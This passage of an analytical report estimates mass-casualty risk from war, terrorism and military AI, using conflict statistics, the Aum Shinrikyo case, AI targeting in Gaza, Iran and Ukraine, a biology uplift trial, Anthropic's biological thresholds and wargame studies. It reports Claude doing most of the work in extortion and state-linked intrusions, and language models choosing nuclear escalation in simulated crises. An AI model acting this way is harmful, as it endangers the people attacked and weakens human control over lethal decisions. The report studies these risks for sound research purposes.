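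All these ceilings apply to weapons that people already understand, so they cannot rule out a worse one being invented. Physicists first proposed nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima, and AI may shorten the time between an idea and a working device. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30 by 2120, though no one can check that estimate against experience.

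## What past and present wars and attacks show

Nobody has yet fought the kind of machine war that worries Aguirre and Scharre, so estimates of its death toll rest on reasoning about weapons and crises. The long record of ordinary wars gives some idea of how large the next one could be.

### The sizes of past wars

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British pioneer of weather forecasting, argued in the mid-twentieth century that wars between states follow two simple patterns. New wars begin at a constant average rate, and their death tolls follow a power law, a distribution in which huge events are rare but far from negligible. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on 95 wars from 1823 to 2003 and found that the data fit them well. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Among the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the probability that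 a war killed more than $x$ combatants was roughly

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{7061}\right)^{-0.53}$$

Wars ten times as deadly are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. Human heights vary far less. Clauset illustrates the difference by noting that if American heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

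If each tenfold increase in size makes a war only 3.4 times rarer, larger wars contribute about three times as much to expected deaths as wars a tenth as large. Someone who planned for a typical war would miss nearly all of the expected harm. The median war between states killed about 7,900 combatants (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*). The Second World War killed 16.6 million combatants, over 2,000 times as many.

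The formula also gives a rough chance of another war that size. Clauset's rate implies about 52 wars per century. Just over half of them pass 7,061 battle deaths, and about 1.6 percent of those reach 16.6 million. That gives 0.46 such wars per century, or a 37 percent chance of at least one. Clauset gets 43 percent, presumably because he averages over many fitted versions of the curve instead of using only the best one.

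Extended further, the same curve implies about a 5 percent chance per century of a war with 1 billion battle deaths, and about a 1.7 percent chance of a war with more battle deaths than there are people alive. The second is impossible, so the curve must stop holding somewhere between the number of battle deaths in the Second World War and the world's population, but past wars don't show where.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to deal with this problem directly. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and scaled the tolls to a world population of 7.2 billion. Fitted in the ordinary way, their data also imply an infinite average toll. They therefore transformed each toll $Y$ into

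$$\varphi(Y) = L - H \log\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

where $L$ is the smallest toll considered and $H$ is the world's population. The transformation barely changes ordinary wars but moves the death of everyone out to infinity, so that standard methods for unbounded data apply. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the curve there and converted the result back. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths (in today's terms), the observed average was 17.7 million and the corrected average 36.9 million. The observed average is too low because a sample of this size will usually lack the very largest events that the curve allows.

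The correction assumes that one curve holds from ordinary wars to near-extinction. The deadliest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed about 19 percent of humanity, so the data can't test the curve beyond that point. The death tolls for old wars are also unreliable. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, equivalent to about 390 million in today's population, but Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be ten times lower. When they varied the tolls and dropped some events at random, the shape of the curve hardly changed. This makes the heavy tail a fairly secure finding, but the exact chance of a war that kills billions remains uncertain.

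Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reached similar conclusions by a different method. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that, with 50 wars in a century, there is about a 13 percent chance that one will kill more than 1 percent of the world's population (then at least 70 million people) in battle. He also estimated that any given war has about a 1 percent chance of being more intense than every international war of the past two centuries. The chance that at least one of 50 wars would be that intense is then 39 percent. This is close to Clauset's figure, but the two measures differ and both men used the same data set.

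### Whether war is declining

These probabilities hold only if the future resembles the past. Many scholars, most famously the psychologist Steven Pinker, think it won't, because no war on the scale of the world wars has happened since 1945.

Clauset tested whether this "long peace" could be luck. He counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. When he simulated history with constant risks, 62 percent of the runs contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the post-war one. The peace would have to last about another hundred years to be strong evidence that the risks had changed. Cirillo and Taleb make the same point about conflicts with at least 5 million deaths, which were on average about 93 years apart. Even with no change in the underlying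 risk, sixty years without one would be slightly more likely than not.

Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes instead of mainly the largest, and found that battle deaths per war most likely fell around 1950. Nygård told Science Norway that wars since the Korean War have killed a quarter as many people as those before it, though his colleagues regard the date of the break as uncertain. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* describes a separate analysis by Fagan and colleagues that also found breaks in 1950 and 1910, and possible ones in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s. With so many candidates, 1950 looks less like a unique turning point. *Pi-Change* (2026) also supports the long peace, but its method assumed from the start that 1914 and 1939 were likely dates for a change.

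The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Clauset says his results rule out a dramatic shift, but not a moderate one. If Nygård is right and every war, large or small, is now a quarter of its former size, then on Clauset's curve the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War would fall from 43 percent per century to about 24 percent. That would be a large improvement, but war would still be near the top of any list of mass-casualty risks.

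A better objection to the gloomy estimates is that some uses of force are much less likely to escalate than others. Braumoeller treats each use of force as a chance for a larger war. Pinker replied, in National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike*, that firing cruise missiles into Sudan, as the United States did in 1998, carried far less risk of escalation than invading Iraq. This seems right, so the number of conflicts alone is a weak guide to the danger.

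Clauset and colleagues tracked annual battle deaths in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Large wars mostly became large because the fighting intensified, and models without escalation could not reproduce the observed wars. In any year, a conflict was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. Civil wars tended to become less deadly once they were very large, but wars between states did not. If the speed of autonomous weapons made escalation even slightly more likely than restraint, the largest wars could become considerably larger. But the data on wars between states cover only 22 conflicts, and annual death counts cannot show the escalation within minutes that Scharre fears.

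### Deaths in 2025

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports that about 244,600 people were killed in 2025. Its data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a standard source on organised violence. States took part in 65 conflicts, the most since the series began in 1946, and 13 of them each caused more than 1,000 battle deaths. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record.

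| Type of violence in 2025 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Conflicts involving at least one state | About 153,600 |
| of which Russia and Ukraine | At least 94,700 |
| Deliberate killing of civilians ("one-sided violence") | About 76,500 |
| Conflicts between non-state groups | About 14,500 |

(The first figure is the total minus the other two categories.)

PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, puts the total at 188,000 for 2024 and attributes the rise to Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. The Uppsala breakdown suggests that Sudan was the main cause. One-sided violence grew by more than 400 percent, mainly because of a series of massacres after a paramilitary force took the city of El Fasher. That is an increase of at least 61,000 deaths, while the total grew by about 57,000, so deaths in all the other categories combined must have fallen slightly, unless the two sources used different versions of the data.

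As far as anyone knows, advanced technology contributed little to the sharpest recent increase in killing. This counts against the idea that cheap autonomous weapons would make mass murder possible, since armed groups already commit it without them. It doesn't refute Aguirre's worry about governments that kill minorities, because such weapons could still let a smaller force carry out the killing.

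Bogosian's estimate that automation could save 650,000 lives over thirty years is also out of date. At the 2025 level of deaths in wars involving states, cutting deaths by a quarter would save about 1.15 million lives over the same period. A very small rise in the risk of nuclear war would still outweigh that benefit.

### Aum Shinrikyo and other non-state attacks

Terrorist groups have killed far fewer people than armies. The deadliest terrorist attack on record, on September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners, and the 9/11 Commission estimated that it cost the plotters less than half a million dollars. Groups that sought more exotic weapons have killed fewer people. Of these groups, analysts have studied the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo the most.

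Aum had the features people usually worry about: a leader who preached an apocalypse, tens of thousands of followers (including trained scientists), and assets that US Senate investigators put at about 1 billion dollars. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive ever uncovered outside a state.

Aum's biological programme failed. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the cult released what it believed to be a deadly toxin near several targets in 1990, and nobody noticed. A second agent, released over a neighbourhood in 1993, killed some pets and birds but injured no people. Aum had more success with chemical weapons, killing eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) records that its best-known attack, on the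 Tokyo underground in March 1995, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500.

The Tokyo attack was large enough to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk if enough of the injuries were serious. It was tens of thousands of times too small to meet any threshold set in the millions.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on accounts from key insiders to study the difficulties the cult faced. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, says that work with bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's production methods were crude, and it had no reliable way to tell in advance whether its products would work. It also rushed the Tokyo attack because it expected a police raid.

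The only comparable non-state case Bleek lists is the anthrax letters posted to American journalists and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. If so, one person with the right experience did more harm with a biological agent than a rich organisation that lacked such experience. Two cases are very little evidence, but both suggest that skill was scarcer than money or willingness.

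People draw opposite conclusions about AI from Aum's history. A sceptic can argue that a chatbot would have added little, because it provides text and Aum's scientists already had enough to read. Others argue that an adviser who could diagnose each failed batch would have supplied part of what the cult lacked. Aum had no such adviser, so its history cannot settle the question. It does undermine the reassuring idea that failure discourages people, since Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult.

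After these attacks, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Nothing on the scale they feared has happened in about 25 years. Experts can overestimate this danger, which is a reason for caution about similar predictions involving AI.

### AI targeting in Libya, Gaza and Iran

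The first widely reported case of an autonomous weapon hunting people may not have involved an autonomous attack. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had attacked a retreating convoy the year before, using drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish Kargu-2 to hunt it down. The panel said operators had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without needing a data link.

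News reports soon announced the first killing by an autonomous robot, but the panel had not claimed that. Its report does not make clear whether the Kargu-2 or ordinary remotely piloted drones did the damage, and it says that the weapons engaged the convoy "remotely". It does not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 killed without an operator's approval. The manufacturer later said that an operator has to approve an attack. Aguirre fairly cites the Kargu as evidence that states want such weapons, but the Libyan case provides almost no evidence of how deadly they are.

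In Gaza, the contested technology was decision-support software. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had identified up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers decided whether to attack, but some told the magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was male. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

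If the officers' account is right, one person could have approved the entire list in a little over 200 hours, and about 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes. Human approval at that pace does little to limit the number of attacks. But nobody has shown how many of the tens of thousands of deaths in Gaza would have been avoided without the software. Commanders also set the rules on how many civilian deaths were acceptable, and a slower system with the same rules could have led to much of the same killing.

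US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said in March that AI helped his staff sift data within seconds and that people made the final decisions on what to strike. The Washington Post reported that the software also proposed and ranked targets. Iran's long-range attack drones mostly fly to coordinates that someone enters before launch, so people choose those targets too. Air defences were probably the weapons closest to the ICRC's definition of autonomy.

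A strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry had blamed out-of-date targeting data. Errors of this kind predate AI, and the early reports did not establish whether AI contributed to this one. Still, the case shows why it is only limited reassurance that a human made the decision when that person depends on information nobody has time to check.

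### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on the death toll from small drones. Kirichenko (2025) put their share of battlefield casualties at 70 to 80 percent. If they caused the same share of deaths, they killed roughly 66,000 to 76,000 of the 94,700 people in the Uppsala count for 2025. This estimate is rough because drones may kill a larger or smaller share of the people they hit than other weapons do.

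The figures for 2026 come mostly from one side. *Ukraine's drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026), by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January 1 and October 25, about 1,000 a day. The ministry says that every hit is recorded on video and that a government technology body verifies it. But the total may be somewhat exaggerated, because Ukraine is a party to the war and its soldiers earn points for verified hits, which they exchange for more equipment. The total may also count a soldier twice if drones wounded him twice. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, gave a still higher share for drones in September, but *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) makes clear that this was a share of strikes, not casualties.

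Even if the true number were half as high, drones would be injuring and killing more people than one might have expected from Bogosian's doubts about range, shelter and batteries. But his doubts were about attacks on civilians in cities, and drones can reach soldiers in trenches near the front much more easily.

The Ukrainian figures also provide a rough check on Aguirre's guess that half of all lethal drones would kill someone. Ukrainian troops ordered more than 590,000 drones through a single military marketplace during the year. If they used them all, that would be about one casualty for every two drones. But the casualties include the wounded, and the army has other suppliers, so the share of drones that kill someone is probably well below half, even with skilled pilots. Some of the drones were for reconnaissance, so this comparison makes lethal drones look a little less deadly than they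 are.

Casualties have not risen in proportion to the number of drones, either. The ministry's procurement agency contracted for four times as many drones in 2026 as in 2025, but recorded casualties stayed between about 26,000 and 34,000 each month. Deliveries may lag behind contracts, and the number of Russian soldiers within reach may have changed. But the pattern would also fit Russian troops adapting, as Bogosian predicted people would.

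*Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026), a Reuters story published by Cyprus Mail in June, reported that pilots still flew most drones and that Ukraine kept a person involved in combat decisions. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that AI could eventually outpace the people who supervise it.

AI takes over part of many drone flights. A pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and selects a target, and software then keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* describes this ability in many newer systems. Kirichenko says AI has raised the accuracy of one common type of attack drone from between 30 and 50 percent to about 80 percent. These drones fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because the pilot picks the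 target.

Software can also find the target. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator") describes software that spots targets from a kilometre away, sometimes before the pilot can see them. Whether such a drone is autonomous depends on whether the pilot still has to approve the attack.

Most assessments hold that the final step is still ahead:

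- Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, described two armies racing to develop AI drones that could reduce their need for human operators.
- CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found significant progress in partial autonomy, with people still critical to decisions to attack.
- Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews and found no weapon that navigates, detects, selects and strikes entirely by itself.
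- McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thought that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones was plausible within a few years.

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy expects faster change, warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). He has good information, but he also has a reason to make the threat sound urgent to his allies.

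The four wars compare as follows:

| War | What the software did | Who chose the targets | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Possibly searched for and attacked targets without a data link | Unclear | Whether anyone used that function |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Proposed people to attack | Israeli officers, some within about 20 seconds | The army disputes the officers' account |
| Ukraine, 2026 | Guided drones to targets and helped to find them | Mostly pilots | How many strikes go ahead without approval |
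| Iran, 2026 | Sorted data and reportedly ranked targets | American officers, according to their commander | How closely they checked the software's output |

Almost all the recorded deaths thus come from remotely piloted weapons or from attacks that people approved. They are evidence about military AI and drones, but only weak evidence about autonomous weapons. The argument that such weapons would let a few people kill a great many has not really been tested. Ukraine has about a million people in its armed forces, and its pilots rely on that army and on an industry to inflict these casualties.

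It is also hard to say how many deaths drones have added, because they now do much of what artillery used to do, and a soldier killed by a drone might otherwise have died from a shell. Their share of casualties therefore doesn't show whether more people are dying.

### Recorded malicious use

Criminals and governments have used AI to do harm, mostly online. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to break into and extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Three months later it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also produced false information, including passwords that did not work.

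Neither report attributed any deaths to the attacks. However, after criminals disabled a London blood-testing company in 2024, a hospital found that the resulting delays had contributed to one patient's death. There was no known AI involvement, but a similar attack with AI assistance could have the same result. The attack disrupted several large hospitals, and one death is far from a mass-casualty event, which gives some support to the view that manual workarounds limit deaths.

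People who carried out physical attacks have also used chatbots. Police said the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Federal investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had consulted an AI program. In both attacks, only the attacker died. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier because of conversations about gun violence.

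People have therefore died in attacks by users of AI, but the public accounts of these three attacks do not show that any of them would have failed without it. A shooting requires no technical help, and information about simple explosives was available long before chatbots.

Reports of malicious use have become more frequent, and the uses more sophisticated. Part of the increase must come from growth in the number of users and closer monitoring by companies. But companies also miss cases, especially when people run downloaded models on their own computers, so the known cases are a minimum.

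### Events without precedent

No terrorist group has killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon, no two states have fought a nuclear war, and no AI system has escaped human control on a catastrophic scale. It is possible to work out how much reassurance this offers. If an event has a constant probability $p$ each year, the chance of $n$ years without it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest annual probability that fits reasonably well with the quiet years:

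| Event | Years without it | Highest annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack by a non-state group that kills 1,000 people | 31, since the Tokyo attack | About 9% |
| Nuclear war between states | 81, since 1945 | About 3.6% |
| Catastrophic loss of control | 3, taking roughly the period with capable AI agents | About 63% |

These are upper limits, and the true values could be far lower. For biological attacks, the years without one are some evidence of a lower risk. If the risk were 5 percent a year, there would be only a 20 percent chance of 31 years without an attack, compared with 97 percent if the risk were 0.1 percent a year. The record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of nearly five. This evidence applies only to a world without AI that can help with laboratory work, and such AI is now arriving.

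The same method is almost no use for estimating the risk from loss of control. Ord's estimate of a 10 percent existential risk from AI over a century works out to about 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of three years without a disaster was 99.7 percent, compared with 100 percent if there is no risk. No one could distinguish these two cases by waiting, and no one would survive to record an extinction.

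## Experiments on weapons assistance and on AI decisions in simulated crises

Researchers can study some of these dangers before an attack or war occurs. They can test whether an AI model helps people complete a laboratory task, or put a model in charge of an invented country and record what it does. Each experiment covers only a small part of the process that could lead to mass deaths.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

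The simplest way to measure a model's uplift is to compare people who have its help with similar people who do not. The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet.

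Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Participants worked alone and could not ask anyone for help. The models ran without the filters that companies usually add to block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

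The researchers' main measure, fixed in advance, was the share of people who completed three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it did so.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells (one core task) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
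| All three core tasks, estimate from pooled data | | | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, estimate from pooled data | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

(Here p is the chance of seeing at least this large an advantage for the AI group if AI actually made no difference.)

The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that combines all five tasks. Hong and colleagues added them because so few people had finished, so they deserve less weight than the planned comparison. Other results also suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

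The trial could easily have missed a dangerous effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. The actual rates were so low that chance strongly affected the results. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the change. It would have had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. Anterola and colleagues suggested something like a doubling of an attacker's chance of success as a future danger threshold, and this trial cannot rule out an effect of that size.

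Even modest help could matter if it applied at every stage of an attack. If each of three stages became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become about 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The trial's estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, and the top of its interval is below 2.9, so the results show no sign of such compounding.

The trial does count against the most alarming claim about models of that period, that they could quickly turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist. About 95 percent of the AI group failed to complete the core tasks, even with eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

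Some of the reasons may not last. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but newer models designed for biology make fewer such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so low use alone does not explain the result. The AI group's confidence in the models fell over the eight weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

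### From the trial to a real attack

Completing the trial's tasks was much easier than carrying out an attack. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. The trial also simplified some of the work, and nobody tried to make or release anything dangerous.

But an attacker could also have advantages that the participants lacked, such as more time, stronger motivation, or an experienced partner. The trial measured the average effect on a group, while an attack might need only one unusually able person. Hong and colleagues found no type of participant, such as those with more biology experience, that benefited much more than others. However, so few participants completed tasks that this could be checked only for growing cells.

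The result also applies to models that are now well over a year old. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, especially once developers connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. The 2025 data cannot show whether a repeat with current models would find the same small benefit or a large one.

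### Knowledge tests

Results from tests of what models know are much more worrying than those from the trial. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and fixing failed experiments, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places Beam, a new model, among the highest scorers, though only on the 107 of the 279 questions that need no images. The report also gives results for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

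Leading models had already outperformed experts on tests of this kind before the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet the models did not help people complete more of the work, at least among novices. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions, so each question already contains the right technical terms and the relevant details. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, or recognise a wrong answer.

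The tests still have some use despite the trial. A trained biologist can ask good questions and spot bad answers, so high scores may be a better guide to how much a model would help an expert than to how much it would help a novice. Comparisons with human experts also need care, because each expert answers only the questions in their own field.

Trials in which people write plans fall between knowledge tests and laboratory work. As of July 2025, only one of seven large AI companies had reported a trial with human participants on biological weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). In that trial, run by Anthropic, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without an unrestricted version of its model Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The grades measure the quality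 of the written plans, and nobody knows how much a better plan would raise the chance of a successful attack.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic has to decide how dangerous its models are before this evidence is complete. It uses one threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons:

| Threshold | What the model could do | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon | Reached | Reached |
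| CB-2 | Take the place of the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons | Not reached | Not reached |

The second verdict is much less certain than the table suggests. Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" for Mythos 5, and said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic also expressed "some uncertainty" about its judgement on Mythos 5.1.

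The verdict on known weapons does not necessarily contradict the laboratory trial, in which AI made little difference to beginners. The Mythos models are much newer than the ones in the trial, and the company judges what a model could do instead of waiting for a statistically significant difference between two groups. That approach is reasonable for a safety policy, but it means that a statement such as "this model has reached CB-1" does not measure how much more likely an attack has become.

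MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, found that the verdict on new weapons for Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on tests run by people. Experts and non-experts worked with the model and assessed whether it showed good strategic judgement, produced expert-level ideas and identified the limits of its advice, and it fell short. These are probably the right qualities to test, but such tests are slow, and the results depend on who the testers are and how hard they try. The reviewers knew of no automated test for this threshold newer than one from May 2026.

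Anthropic's warning about well-resourced attackers qualifies the argument that AI matters most to small groups because states already employ experts. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic adds that access to the full abilities of leading models could speed these programmes up. However, neither the agencies' finding nor a trial with novices can show how much AI would help them.

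Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, without waiting for a clear verdict. The forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that the company took precautions against CB-2 dangers even though it had judged the model to be below that threshold. The post proposes intermediate warning levels based on which obstacles a model removes for an attacker. These would fit the evidence better than a single threshold, because a model could remove one obstacle long before it replaced a whole team of experts.

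### Early crisis simulations

Experiments on escalation test the models' own choices. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days. They could send messages and choose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, while another model described the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

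All five models escalated at first, even from the neutral start, and built up their countries' armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took nuclear action. Nuclear actions made up 0.13 to 0.21 percent of all actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

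Nuclear actions can look very rare or very common, depending on whether one counts actions or simulations. From the neutral start, where no one had attacked anyone, GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. This was only 0.21 percent of its actions, because each simulation contained several hundred.

Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. They did not know how people would have acted under the same rules, so they could not show that the models were more aggressive than human leaders.

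### Comparing models with human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame. In 48 teams, 214 national-security experts played advisers to the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, teams recommended a response and decided how the navy could use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game by simulating teams of experts.

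GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the comparison may have missed some real differences. The models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless attacked, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. Because the models were more cautious about opening fire, it would be wrong to describe them simply as more aggressive than the experts.

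Of the three models, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was also the most likely to fire on Chinese vessels. A model's agreement with people on most decisions offers little reassurance if it disagrees with them about when to fire.

The simulated discussions were poor. The imaginary experts agreed in what Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony", and it made no significant difference whether the model was told to play pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A real staff may avoid a bad decision because one member objects, and a model that simulates a staff this badly can't replace that check.

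### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in a game between two nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played every rival six times and a copy of itself once.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating further by accident, and only the side responsible learned that it was an accident.

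| Result | Share of games, or number |
|---|---|
| At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons | 95% of games |
| At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | 76% of games |
| A side reached full strategic nuclear war | 3 times |
| of which a model chose it deliberately | 1 time (Gemini) |
| A model made a concession or surrendered | Never |

(Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use against military forces in a battle, and strategic ones for attacks on an enemy's homeland.)

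GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look far more restrained than it was. Payne suspects that training against harmful behaviour makes the model reluctant to escalate but does not stop it when the alternative is certain defeat. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

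Many news reports gave the 95 percent figure without explaining it. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its actions. Both figures can be right. The average game had about 16 turns, and so about 32 actions. If each action had an independent 9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be

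$$1 - (1-0.09)^{32} \approx 95\%$$

The share of games with a nuclear strike seems the more relevant figure, since one strike is enough for a disaster. But that share also depends on how long the games last, and a real crisis has no set number of turns.

The game's rules are a bigger problem. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. This rewarded the models for getting close to nuclear war, even though they may have learned from their training data that it is terrible. The models also had no voters, allies or families to lose.

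Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about human crises. Military planners use wargames to study how people think under pressure, but a game without people can show only how models behave. Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. Books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve and much less about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model that learns from these texts may pick up the exaggeration. This explanation is plausible, but neither Payne nor Panda and Reddie tested it.

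### Later tests with very different results

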